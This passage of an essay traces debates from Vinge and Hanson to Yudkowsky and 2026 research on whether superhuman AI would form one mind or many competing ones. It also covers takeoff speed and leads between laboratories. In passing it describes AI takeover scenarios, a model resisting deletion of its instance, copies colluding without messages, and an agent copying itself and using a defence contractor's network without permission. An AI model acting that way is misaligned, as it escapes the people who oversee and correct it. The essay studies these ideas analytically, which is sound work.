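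Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at many different speeds, some far faster than speech or writing. Two engineers who design a bridge together have to put every idea into words, so each keeps her own memories and opinions. If a link carried thoughts between them as quickly as they travel within each brain, it would be hard to say where one engineer stopped and the other began. Vinge asked what would happen to the idea of a self once pieces of a self could be copied and merged, and its size could change to suit the problem. He suggested that in a future ethics, the distinction between self and others might depend on the bandwidth of the connection between them.

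Suppose ten machines in Lisbon share all their thoughts, ten in Oslo do the same, and a slow line joins the two groups. By Vinge's test there are two minds. A much faster cable would make them one mind, and cutting that cable would make them two again, even though the number of machines stays the same.

The speed of light puts some limit on this. Light takes about nine milliseconds to travel from Lisbon to Oslo, which would feel like two and a half hours to a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person. Very fast minds would therefore have a reason to stay small and local, and distant groups would diverge unless they slowed down to wait for each other.

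A superhuman mind that acts as one may still contain many minds. Vinge came to think that its self-aware part might be no deeper than a human. This part would make decisions using what an immense inner society passed up to it, and would seem like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. He had described the members of such a society in 1993, when he wrote that physical extinction might not be the scariest possibility. Some might be as intelligent as people yet do nothing but process signals, and others might have a single-minded dedication that would put a human in a mental hospital.

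### Bacteria and corporations

Vinge turned to competition among the superhuman minds themselves in *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?* (1996), an essay for the British National Science Fiction Convention. He thought people fear evolution because they picture one animal succeeding at another's expense, and he offered two other models.

Very different types of bacteria swap genes, so losers as well as winners contribute to later solutions. When oxygen poisoned the air almost two billion years ago, the bacteria that couldn't tolerate it disappeared from the open surface but survived in niches. Vinge compared bacteria to a library with some musty, unlit corners where nothing is forgotten. Corporations also compete mainly through knowledge. When a corporation fails, very few people die, and its employees' knowledge can be useful elsewhere. Companies can also grow, merge and break up, which gives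 them a complexity that bacteria lack.

Vinge imagined billions of connected reasoning machines, many of them superhuman, whose boundaries keep shifting. A very large mind forms to work on a hard problem and later breaks up into smaller ones, perhaps only human-sized, for jobs that require mobility or where connections are poor. The losers of a competition continue to take part. He found this world frightening because it undermines the idea of a lasting self, but he wrote that it "need not be a cruel world".

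Vinge's vision is closer to Moravec's than it sounds. When one of Moravec's Exes eats another, the winner also keeps the loser's useful thoughts. Whether that is a killing or a merger depends on how much the loser's separate identity matters, and Vinge expected separate identity to matter less and less.

It would still matter to humans who had not changed themselves. In both models the knowledge survives, but whoever had it may not. Vinge notes that bacteria consume one another, and a bacterium whose genes live on in others may itself be dead. When a company goes bankrupt, its employees survive because the company isn't their body and no court lets creditors take their food. AI developers can already train a new model on an older model's answers and then switch the older one off.

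A violin maker might teach the network everything she knows in a month. After that she would have nothing more to offer but would still need food. She could not join the network as the machines do, because she can communicate with them only at the speed of speech. The anaerobic bacteria are a more hopeful precedent, but they kept only the places that oxygen-using organisms could not use.

Vinge did not claim that these humans would be safe. In 1998 he thought superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure and little need of the people left behind. He suggested they might prefer to live elsewhere, such as on the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster, but added that "second and third rate superhumans" might remain in our part of the world. The best he could ask for in 1993 was that humans would become their own successors and that those who stayed as they were would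 be treated kindly. He liked a rule he remembered from Good, which was to treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you, but he admitted that it was hard to say what anyone would gain by following it. A mind that expected to meet a stronger one might have some reason to do so.

### A mind as a market

Drexler had meanwhile helped work out how a market could run inside a computer. In *Markets and Computation* (1988), he and the computer scientist Mark Miller proposed "agoric" systems, named after the Greek word for a marketplace. Machine owners charge programs for memory and processor time. Programs pass these costs on to whoever uses their services, and may add a royalty for their authors. Fast memory costs more than disk storage, much as land in a business district costs more than land in a suburb. A program that can't pay its rent loses its space.

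Suppose a program has worked out a delivery route that other programs request twice an hour. Recomputing the route costs 2 units each time, or 4 an hour, while storing it costs 3 an hour, so the program stores it. If other programs then bid the price of that memory up to 5 units an hour, the program deletes the route and frees the space for a more valuable use. Because programs respond to prices in this way, nobody has to plan the use of the whole machine.

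Miller and Drexler expected small programs to join into firms that give orders internally, "islands of central direction in a sea of trade", because accounting and negotiation add overhead. If one person owns the machine and all the programs, the money only circulates among them and serves as a way of keeping accounts. A market inside a computer system therefore doesn't show whether the system serves one owner or many.

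They also separated intelligence from will. They argued that human society is probably the most intelligent system known, because it achieves things that one person could do only with superhuman genius. Yet society as a whole typically has no goals. Its members set the goals, and one can judge its intelligence by how many of them it can achieve, and how quickly and efficiently. On this view, superhuman intelligence could exist without any superhuman agent. Vinge wrote of a network that might "wake up", but a market could do superhuman work without doing so.

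Alexander Chislenko, who worked at MIT, wrote in his comment for Hanson's 1998 debate that his ideal world would be a "free-market Society of Mind". The phrase builds on Marvin Minsky's theory that a mind is a society of many simple agents. Chislenko wanted a world with many different goals, coordinated without force. He feared a lopsided, fragile "super-Borg" in which one mind had absorbed the rest.

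Chislenko was also trying to improve on prices. A program might learn from a price that a map costs 5 units, but not that the map is useless without a compass that somebody else is selling. In *Hyper-economy*, Chislenko and Ramakrishnan (1998) proposed that agents exchange prices along with knowledge of how useful groups of resources are in particular situations. Like Vinge, Chislenko expected fixed identities to dissolve. He thought purposes would outlast the temporary teams of small units that carried them out, and advised people to think of themselves as processes.

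The agoric market needs much firmer boundaries than Vinge's minds have. Miller and Drexler insisted that no program should be able to read or alter another's contents, since otherwise programs would steal the knowledge that others were trying to sell. Vinge's minds gain much of their power by opening themselves to one another, but a mind has no reason to pay for thoughts it can already read, so merging leaves them less to trade. Minds that want to keep charging for what they know therefore have a reason to stay apart, and ownership could keep agents separate even where merging was technically easy.

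### One buyer or a thousand

A supermarket chain could use a thousand copies of one AI model to buy food, one for each shop. The copies would have identical weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. During the day, each copy would have notes on only its own deals. At night, a program would combine the notes, so that by morning every copy would have all of them.

Counting sets of weights gives one agent, while counting distinct memories gives a thousand at noon and one at dawn. If each copy tries to raise its own shop's profit, the copies will bid against one another for scarce strawberries, so it makes sense to treat them as a thousand rivals. The chain could make them behave like a single buyer by changing one line of their instructions, so that they all try to raise the whole chain's profit.

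If a competing chain uses the same model, the two chains' copies might stop bidding against each other without exchanging a message, because each can predict what the other will do. A competition authority would then have to decide whether two companies had colluded or one model had made the same decision twice. Moravec's antitrust clauses would face the same problem, because splitting a company in two achieves little if both halves run the same mind.

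*Where is the Mind?* (2026) calls this the individuation problem, the question of which processes in language models belong to the same mind. One approach groups processes into one mind if a simple, coherent set of beliefs and desires predicts what they do. By that test, the change in the supermarket's instructions turns a thousand agents into one.

A model's own idea of what it is may matter too. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) compares models that identify with different things, such as their weights, their goal or a single running instance, and finds that they try to preserve whatever they identify with. If the supermarket deleted one copy while the others carried on, that copy would lose little if it identified with its goal, but might resist if it identified with its own running instance.

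Courts will need to count AIs before philosophers agree on how to do it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a man who lets Claude, an AI assistant, speed up his home Internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, they bring in agents built by other companies, and one of the agents uses a defence contractor's network without permission. There may be one Claude agent here or eighteen. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue that punishment can deter AI agents only if it falls on the agent that did the harm, so the law has to be able to tell them apart.

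Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", which humans own and AIs run. It holds money and computing power, and only an AI with its digital certificate can act on its behalf. A manager that gives the certificate to an AI with other goals may lose the corporation's assets, so managers have a strong reason to choose carefully, and corporations that choose badly go broke. Arbel and colleagues expect each surviving corporation to end up with one coherent set of goals, however many programs it contains. The programs could then merge and split as freely as Vinge imagined, while the law kept track of each corporation by its bank account. This works only if AIs can't easily get computing power outside their corporations, since fines would do little to deter an agent with a hidden supply.

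### Waking up without anyone noticing

In *Singularity*, a message that Hanson forwarded to the Extropians, Vinge (1998) ranked possible futures by likelihood, though he called it foolish to bet. He put "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution" first, meaning a sudden change spread over many small processors. Second was a future in which no Singularity happened because people failed to manage complex software. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", Gregory Stock's idea that humans and their machines are becoming one giant organism. Vinge expected Metaman to take off gently, and recalled a man at a 1982 conference who thought this takeoff had happened centuries ago.

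Vinge's favourite future thus combines the speed of the seed AI with the many parts of a market. He did not say whether those parts would form one mind. He probably thought the question had no lasting answer, since he expected minds to be so fluid.

Vinge also suggested how to tell which of the two outcomes was coming. If engineers went on designing large programs step by step, he would bet on failure. If they turned to unpredictable, biological methods, the Singularity was likely. Today's leading AI systems learn their behaviour in training, and their makers can't fully explain how they work, so by his test the Singularity is likely.

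Researchers now study in detail how a network might become more capable than its members. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence could first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of it. In their example, one agent finds a company's filings, a second extracts the figures, a third analyses them, and a fourth hands out the work and writes the report. None of the four could produce the report alone. Tomašev and colleagues expect such networks to grow because cheap specialist agents are good enough for most jobs.

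A patchwork might not arrive at any clear moment. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve alone. They also suggest watching for stable clusters with high-bandwidth links, which is close to Vinge's test for where a self ends. They say the change could also be sudden if somebody introduced a better program for dividing up the work.

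Their case has weakened in one respect since December 2025. Most models then could not complete software tasks that took a person three hours. The best ones now often finish a day's work or more, so a single model needs less help from others. But companies also run their strongest models in teams, so collectives remain in use even as models improve.

*Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) gives a mathematical model of how a group of agents can suddenly begin to coordinate as a whole. Agents that share a task queue or a body of code get in one another's way if they all do the same thing, so they gain by taking different roles. Rather crude agents can maintain a division between a coder and a reviewer, but not a whole organisation. An operator can push the group over the threshold to system-wide coordination just by improving how messages travel, without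 changing any agent, and tests of individual agents would not detect the shift. The model does not show that any real network is near such a threshold, but it fits Vinge's guess in 1993 that the decisive event would surprise even the researchers, who thought they were "just tweaking some parameters".

The DeepMind group wants agents to trade in markets cut off from the open Internet and the real financial system, with people checking their output before it has any effect outside. Vinge's objection to Drexler's rules applies here too. A market where a person must approve every payment will be slower than one without such checks, and firms in a hurry will be tempted to use the faster one.

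## The seed AI: the argument that one program would outrun the rest

Vinge expected a runaway but left open how many minds it would produce. Yudkowsky pictured it starting with one program that rewrites itself. People who accept this picture usually expect that program to end up ahead of everybody else.

Good's argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) starts with a machine that already surpasses every human, so it doesn't cover machines that are still less able than people. He thought building such an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought or both, and he proposed a theory of how assemblies of nerve cells might hold memories and meanings. He considered it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century.

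In a November 1999 message to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky wrote that he had invented the term "seed AI" and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. The understanding matters because ordinary programs can already improve code without it. A compiler, which translates a programmer's text into machine instructions, can make those instructions run faster, and it can do the same to its own code. The new compiler runs faster but applies the same optimizations, so compiling it again yields almost no further improvement.

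Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, described the stages between a compiler and an AI whose self-improvement accelerates. At first the AI has a few fixed routines for improving itself and uses them up. Later it can see many possible improvements, but only its human programmers can make it clever enough to see new kinds. Finally, its own changes sometimes let it see improvements that it couldn't see before. Yudkowsky compared this to a ladder, and asked whether the AI can see enough improvements from each rung to reach the next one. He insisted that this was not an easy way to get intelligence, because human programmers would do nearly all the work for a long time, and a program without some real intelligence to start with would remain a compiler forever.

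Yudkowsky also distinguished weak from strong self-improvement. Human culture is an example of the weak kind, because people keep adding to a stock of knowledge with brains that have hardly changed in fifty thousand years. In strong self-improvement, the thing that does the improving gets better too. He knew of no natural process that works this way.

### Four premises

One program outruns all the others only if four things are true:

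1. Self-improvement speeds up further self-improvement.
2. The gains stay inside one system.
3. A short lead becomes decisive power.
4. No rival catches up in time.

Good's intelligence explosion needs only the first of these. The other three are needed to conclude that one program would win, and they depend heavily on speed. Suppose one laboratory is thirteen weeks ahead of another. If their programs' ability doubles once a year, the leader's program is about a fifth more able than its rival's. With the same lead but ability doubling every week, the leader's program is 8,192 times as able.

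However, speed doesn't help the leading laboratory pull away if others can copy its program. If the second laboratory gets a copy every Sunday, the leader is never more than one doubling ahead.

### Making oneself 1 per cent smarter

Most of the arguments about these premises first came up in the exchange on Vinge's singularity that Hanson organised in 1998. In his own comment, Hanson examined a simple picture he thought many people had in mind. An artificial engineer redesigns itself to be 1 per cent smarter. This makes it a slightly better engineer, so it finishes the next 1 per cent a little sooner.

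Say the first step takes a month. If every later step goes 1 per cent faster and is no harder than the one before, the total time in months is

1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + 1/1.01³ + … = 101.

Infinitely many steps fit into less than eight and a half years. Three days before the end, the engineer is about a thousand times as smart as when it started, and all the remaining steps happen in those three days. No physical machine could keep this up, so the assumption must fail somewhere, but it might fail only after the engineer had become far smarter than humans.

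The result is very different if the steps get harder. Doubling the engineer's intelligence takes 70 steps of 1 per cent, and the table shows how many months each doubling takes.

| Each step is harder than the last by | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51 | 25 | 13 | Infinite after 101 months |
| 0.5% | 59 | 42 | 30 | Infinite after 202 months |
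| 1% | 70 | 70 | 70 | Steady exponential growth |
| 2% | 100 | 200 | 400 | Each doubling takes twice as long |

The engineer gets smarter in every row. An explosion also requires that its ability rise faster than the difficulty of the work.

Hanson thought that improvements normally get harder to make as fast as the ability to make them grows, because people make the easiest ones first. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas early, so each further year adds less. Average intelligence test scores rose a great deal during the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. Computers made engineers much more productive for decades, but chips did not improve any faster, because each generation was harder to design than the last.

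Yudkowsky had published a bolder version of the calculation, in which computers take over making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so speed becomes infinite after four years. Hanson replied that the human population had tripled since 1930 without any matching fall in the time computers took to double in speed. He also doubted that doubling the number of computer researchers would halve that time. Yudkowsky then explained that he had meant the calculation to illustrate positive feedback, not to describe a plausible future.

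A general program also has difficulty determining whether a change is an improvement. A new memory system might make it better at chemistry but worse at detecting its own mistakes. It has to test the new version on many kinds of task, and some of those tests take as long as the events they involve. J. S. Hall adds that even if humans can build a mind equal to their own, and that mind can build another equal mind, it doesn't follow that any of them can improve itself without limit.

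### Breakthroughs and bottlenecks

Max More had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he saw no reason it would quickly produce anything much smarter. The world already contained plenty of human-level minds, including cognitive scientists, and they had not found a way to raise human intelligence to a higher level. He thought a faster mind would still have to wait for experiments, and that extra speed would not make much difference without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence.

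Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised. He started listing the properties of a self-improving AI that would decide the matter, but realised, according to his announcement of 7 September, that the list needed its own page. That page became *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which was already very long and only half finished.

Yudkowsky answered More in *Singularity Analysis* (1998). He argued that an AI with every human ability would also have a computer's abilities, so it would be more than human-level. He imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov with the chess computer Deep Blue inside his head. Kasparov could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and, a fraction of a second later, have the results of a million examined moves. An AI could also have a sense for program code, much as people have a visual system for shapes. Human programmers have no such sense and must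 reason through every line.

Hardware would also help. In his 2002 paper, Yudkowsky noted that the front part of the brain grew about sixfold, relative to other primates, over five million years of human evolution. Computing power that doubles every eighteen months grows sixfold in less than four years. A project with an impressive result might also attract enough money to rent hundreds of times as much computing power at once. Yudkowsky did not mention that a result impressive enough to attract investors will usually attract competitors too.

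Yudkowsky described the AI's progress in terms of its computing power, the efficiency of its code and its intelligence. A more intelligent AI writes more efficient code, which makes it more intelligent on the same computer. If one change adds 10 points of intelligence and each gain makes possible another half as large, the total gain is 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, or 20 points. If each gain is nine tenths as large as the one before, the total is 100 points. If each is at least as large as the one before, the total grows without limit. Yudkowsky called the start of this unlimited growth the Transcend Point, and guessed that an AI would reach it when it understood its own architecture well enough to design new abilities.

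He concluded from this, in an e-mail that Yudkowsky forwarded to the list on 1 October, that the curve is either flat or sharp at any moment. He thought a self-improving AI would get stuck, break through and perhaps get stuck again, and would improve slowly only when people worked on it or gave it more computing power.

The conclusion is too strong if the ratio of each gain to the one before changes. Suppose the first gain is 10 points, the second is 1.2 times as large, the third is 1.1 times as large as the second, and the ratio keeps falling by 0.1 each round. The gains grow to a little over 13 points, then shrink, and end after totaling about 84. This AI takes off but then runs out of easy improvements. Yudkowsky accepted that a takeoff could stop, but he guessed that it would stop far above the human level. Nothing in the mathematics supports that guess over a lower figure.

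Hanson complained on 25 September that feedback alone did not imply explosive growth, because many systems have feedback and very few explode. Even under Yudkowsky's equation for growing technology, the growth might take centuries, depending on the constants. He wanted an argument about the rate of growth but kept getting descriptions of what a superintelligence could eventually do.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about which history was relevant. Hanson pointed to human experience, in which whole economies improve together through many small steps, and asked why an isolated seed AI should find a long series of big, easy ones. Yudkowsky answered that nature had no precedent for a mind that redesigns itself, since a separate process, evolution, had designed humans. But he also cited the sudden rise of modern humans and a handful of breakthroughs in AI. Hanson noted that these were analogies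 too. He argued that cultures have long changed themselves by changing what they teach their young. Modern humans may have brought a sharp rise in the rate of growth, he said, but their number did not increase a hundredfold in a few years. And if AI depended on half a dozen big ideas, they would fit on one page, and anyone who had read it would be nearly as good at AI as an expert.

Later progress in AI partly supports each of them. The basic design of today's language models fits into a short paper, but reading it isn't enough to train a leading model, which also takes years of practical experience, a great deal of data and a very large data centre. One of Hanson's examples has not held up. He relied on Douglas Lenat, whose program EURISKO revised its own rules of thumb in the early 1980s. Lenat concluded that further progress required people to enter millions of pieces of common knowledge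 by hand, but language models have since made that unnecessary.

Yudkowsky admitted that More could be right. All humans have roughly the same intelligence, and that might be because every kind of mind gets stuck at that level. He thought this unlikely, because the brain can't redesign its own circuits and so humans have never tried to go higher that way. In the 2002 paper he added that human intelligence is probably near the bottom of the range that allows science, because the first species clever enough to wonder about its intelligence would do so as soon as it could. This is a good reason to expect AI to pass the human level, but it doesn't show that AI will pass it quickly. In 1998 he allowed that a seed AI short of computing power could stay at about the human level for as long as ten years. A stall of even two years would give other laboratories time to build their own seed AIs.

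### What a lead can buy

More's second objection was that a superintelligence trying to change the world would need money and the help of people, companies and other machines. It would mostly have to work at their pace, so he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Businesses, for example, had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work.

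Suppose a program designs a far better battery in one afternoon. Its owner still needs lithium, a factory, safety tests and customers. Suppliers learn something about the design from the owner's orders, and competitors can buy the finished battery and take it apart. Dependence on the wider economy therefore slows the leader and spreads its gains, which counts against two of the premises.

Yudkowsky answered this objection with nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom. He thought a sufficiently clever AI could solve the remaining research problems and use existing laboratory equipment, such as machines that make proteins from DNA instructions, to produce the first self-copying assembler. The AI would then no longer need anybody's factories. Yudkowsky admitted on 17 September that he could not picture nanotechnology himself and was taking Drexler's word for what it could do.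 As of 2026, nobody has built such an assembler. His answer to More therefore depends on a second invention, the assembler, arriving very soon after the AI.

A few months before the exchange, Hanson (1998) distinguished two modes of economic growth in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*. In the familiar slow mode, people's impatience limits how much they invest, while in a fast mode, returns are so high that only the world's total wealth limits investment. Historical trends suggested a switch to the fast mode in about a century and a half, and a new technology could bring it forward only by raising returns enormously. Such a boom would happen across the whole economy, so it would enrich investors worldwide and would not need to start in one laboratory.

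A recent argument makes More's objection look somewhat weaker. The economist Friedrich Hayek held that central planning fails because useful knowledge is scattered among millions of people. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that powerful AI changes this by turning local know-how into recorded knowledge and by letting one decision-maker process far more of it. A shop manager who alone knows which customers will pay late has some bargaining power, but head office needs her less once a program has learned it too. An AI that had absorbed enough of this knowledge would need less cooperation than More assumed. But rivals can copy recorded knowledge more easily than they can hire away every manager, so the same change makes it harder to keep a lead.

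Anders Sandberg asked what it would take for a technology to give its first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else. No other technology could be capable of stopping it, including simple methods such as hiding and infiltration. The owner would have to detect every attempt to develop a competing technology and be far enough ahead to prevent it. The owner would also have to be clearly willing to use the technology, even if desperate groups might strike back irrationally. Nuclear weapons failed this test because the United States, the only country that had them from 1945 to 1949, could not prevent the Soviet Union from building its own.

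Sandberg thought that superintelligence would probably fail the test too, because it would follow years of research by rival groups, with visible prototypes. He argued that the gap between groups widens if the leader's technology grows faster than knowledge spreads, and closes if it grows more slowly. He also doubted that a very small group could stay ahead in everything, since it would lack specialists in most fields. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing on its own was between a small nation and the entire world economy in size. A seed AI that could make itself an expert in every field would escape this limit, but it would already have to be superhuman before it became independent.

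The physicist Michael Nielsen raised a simpler doubt. Richard Feynman was a brilliant physicist but never ran for president, and very intelligent machines might not want to rule either. However, this would prevent a takeover only if every machine capable of one declined to attempt it.

### One designer or several competitors

Moravec and Hanson both expected selection to shape the minds of the future, but Yudkowsky did not. In his comment for the 1998 exchange, he argued that evolution sometimes does better than intelligent design but never better than superintelligent design, so superintelligence would override the results of evolution. He was equally doubtful that game theory, the mathematics of conflict and cooperation, would apply, because after the Singularity there might be no conflicting goals, no scarce resources and perhaps no more than one agent.

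Bostrom came to a similar view more cautiously. He wrote that economics could predict some of the behaviour of several independent, competing agents, but he suspected that there might not be several. In that case the future would depend on the values of whoever created the first superintelligence. Each plausible set of values would lead to a different future, in which the matter within reach would gradually take whatever form those values favoured most.

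Hanson replied to Yudkowsky that selection would act on AIs as it had on humans, even if machines also passed on what they had learned.

Both views are reasonable, but they start from opposite assumptions about whether the designer has rivals. A superintelligent designer can keep its successors exactly as it likes them if it has no rivals, but not if it competes with another for the same sunlight, any more than Moravec's Exes could. Yudkowsky's claim about evolution therefore depends on one program winning, so it can't be used to prove that one will.

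In 2002 he gave a more direct reason to expect fewer and larger minds. People solve hard problems in groups because individual brains can't get bigger. Six humans do better than one, but one human does much better than six chimpanzees. An AI project might therefore put all its hardware into one mind. This is persuasive for a single project, at least if large minds don't waste much effort on internal communication. But it doesn't reduce the number of projects, so ten companies that each build one enormous mind would still produce ten competitors.

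The 1998 texts argue for speed in great detail but say little about why only one mind should win. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky listed reasons why superintelligences might leave room for humans, and one was that several of them might block one another's plans. He rated this "very slightly plausible" and did not discuss it further. He even named Moravec, whose future is full of competing machines, among the experts who, like him, expected a sudden and drastic change. Later he planned for a single project. A note added to *The Plan to Singularity*, a planning document for his cause, reports that after July 2000 the timeline had shrunk to three stages of one seed AI, which a private research team would design.

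### UberTool and the inventor of the mouse

Ten years after the exchange, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the missing step on the blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. "Foom" is their word for a very sudden takeoff. Hanson thought there was a less than 1 per cent chance that one hand-built AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning, and he thought Yudkowsky put the chance at more than 10 per cent.

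Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, rather than an AI. UberTool has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It sells a few minor patents but keeps the main improvements for its own tool-makers. It continues in private until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Even a tiny chance of success would justify an investment, so Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that there was such a chance.

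Hanson thought the inventor Douglas Engelbart had come closest. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at solving problems, including the problem of making better computer tools. His team built a working hypertext system and in 1968 showed about a thousand computer professionals the mouse, e-mail, video conferencing and text linked like today's web pages. Few people have understood a coming technology so early or so well. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. His people had not become dramatically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that these mostly come from a large community of builders and users.

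Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did too little to improve their makers' ability to build better tools. Suppose new tools make a fifth of a team's work ten times as fast, but people still do the rest at their old speed. The whole job takes 82 per cent as long as before, and even infinitely fast tools would reduce that only to 80 per cent. If machines can do nine tenths of the work in no time, the team becomes ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent it becomes a hundred times as fast. On this reasoning, Engelbart's failure is weak evidence about a program that does all of the work itself, but better evidence about the years beforehand, when machines do some of the work and people still do the slowest parts.

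Hanson also listed factors that affect how far the best competitor in an industry pulls ahead of the others. Leads are larger when winning one round helps a firm win the next, when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and when the first to arrive can easily seize something valuable. They are smaller when information leaks out, when competitors use the same standards and so can understand what leaks, and when firms buy from one another or own shares in one another. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and added others, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work, which he called "recursivity". He also pointed out that an AI might take over poorly defended computers on the Internet and then defend them against other AIs.

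The two men weighted the list differently. Hanson thought information leaked much more easily as history went on. In his view the first form of life wiped out every trace of its competitors, but farming and industry spread from their inventors to other people. Yudkowsky thought an AI would be more like the earlier cases, and asked what distinguished Engelbart from what he considered the two successful takeovers of the world, the rise of life and the rise of the human brain.

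Those takeovers are weak evidence for a single winner, though. Human brains gave one species control of the planet, but its members lived in small bands that fought, traded and copied one another's tools. The descendants of the first living cells also competed with one another. In both cases one design displaced the others, but those that shared it remained rivals. A comparable takeover by machines could just as well produce Moravec's solar system full of Exes as a singleton.

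They also disagreed about how easily AIs could learn from each other. Yudkowsky thought that AIs with different designs would find it very hard to exchange what they knew, so a discovery in one laboratory would not quickly help another. Hanson replied that if sharing was both valuable and difficult, AI designs that made it easier would have a great advantage. Groups of AIs that shared their knowledge would then overtake any AI working alone.

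### The race in 2026

On this last point the evidence now favours Hanson, because gains do not stay inside one system once customers can put questions to it. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers, without needing its code or weights, and the two models can have quite different designs. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (The Next Web, September 2026) reported that American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale. How much this has helped them is uncertain. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026) quoted an American official's view that distillation was the main reason the gap with American models had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

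A laboratory could stop this leak by keeping its best model to itself, as UberTool planned to do, and the leading laboratories do have stronger models than the ones they sell. But training takes billions of dollars' worth of computers, which companies pay for with sales and with investments that depend on expected sales. A company that kept all its models secret would have to complete its runaway self-improvement before it ran out of money.

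The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only some months behind the best private ones. The gaps between the best private models are even smaller. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* (Epoch AI, November 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, had scored 174 on an index that combines many tests. This was five points above the previous record, or about four months of progress at the average pace since September 2024. On 17 November Epoch AI found that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had roughly matched it.

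This is evidence against the premise that no rival catches up in time, though an index can miss real differences between models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI graded both models by hand on tasks from its own research, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower. Published models are also little guide to how far apart the unpublished ones are.

The premise that self-improvement speeds itself up has more support than it had in 1998 or 2008. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested the ability to decide which experiment to do next, a skill that Engelbart's tools left entirely to people. On eight open-ended problems in AI research, a model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding program ran the experiments. The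 model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each problem, and this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

People still do important parts of the work. None of the six models Epoch AI examined in November met the standard Epoch expects of its own staff on any of the tasks. The models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and had trouble picking out the main findings. As with Engelbart's tools, the parts people still do limit how fast the whole can go, even if the models become extremely good at everything else.

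The loop also looks different from the one Yudkowsky described, in which a single program edits its own source code. A company's models write code and choose experiments, its staff and data centres run them, and months later the company has a better model. This is closer to Good's account, in which one machine designs the next. It also means that the whole company improves itself, with employees who can leave for a competitor and suppliers who sell the same chips to everyone.

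No laboratory has yet turned a lead of a few months into power that the others can't challenge. Believers in the seed AI can answer that this is to be expected before the Transcend Point, when a lead still gives little advantage. That is a fair answer, but the leading companies use similar methods and amounts of computing power, so they would probably reach that point within months of one another. If the runaway then took two years, a competitor four months behind would begin its own runaway when the leader was a sixth of the way through. If it took a week, the competitor would be too late, unless it had copied the program or could persuade a government to switch off the leader's computers.

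## How far the single-AI picture took over, 1996 to 2008

The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky helped to found in July 2000, planned from the start for a single self-improving program. The claim that this picture had displaced the idea of a competitive machine economy could mean three different things, each of which would have left different evidence.

Somebody may have refuted the older picture. If so, there should be a text that shows what is wrong with one of its claims, such as Hanson's claim that copying drives wages down, and Hanson should then have dropped the claim or failed to defend it. Or people may have stopped talking about machine economies, so that papers and list messages on the subject dwindled and newcomers never heard of it. Or they may have kept talking about machine economies while basing their plans on something else. Evidence for this would come more from plans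 and budgets than from debates.

Silence is the hardest of these to prove. Extropians messages from 1996 survive in copies on a personal website, and conversations at conferences and in chat rooms mostly went unrecorded. Yudkowsky also kept rewriting his web pages. He began planning *The Plan to Singularity* in 1999, but the surviving copy dates from April 2001 and opens with a note that much of it is obsolete. A name missing from a bibliography is also weak evidence, since writers often leave out what they think every reader knows.

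### Powers in the plural

In November 1996 Yudkowsky, who was seventeen, told the Extropians list that a smarter being can invent still smarter beings, so everything goes to infinity. Hanson objected that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that each step took longer than the last, and that people knew far too little to rule this out. Yudkowsky replied on 16 November with his calculation about computers that speed up their own development. The two were already arguing about speed twelve years before their well-known debate. Neither asked how many superhuman minds there would be, though Yudkowsky used the plural "Powers", a word from Vinge's fiction.

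Two days later, in *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) announced an essay called "Staring Into the Singularity". By his own summary, it was meant to emphasize how incomprehensible smarter-than-human beings are, and it explained why discussing life after the Singularity is futile. It also urged people to get there as fast as possible. If he was right, Moravec's speculations about the Exes were a waste of time, even if they were true. His argument is a reason to stop discussing machine societies, but it doesn't refute any claim about them. It also doesn't apply to Hanson's uploads, which begin with ordinary human minds, and it would count equally against predicting that only one Power will exist.

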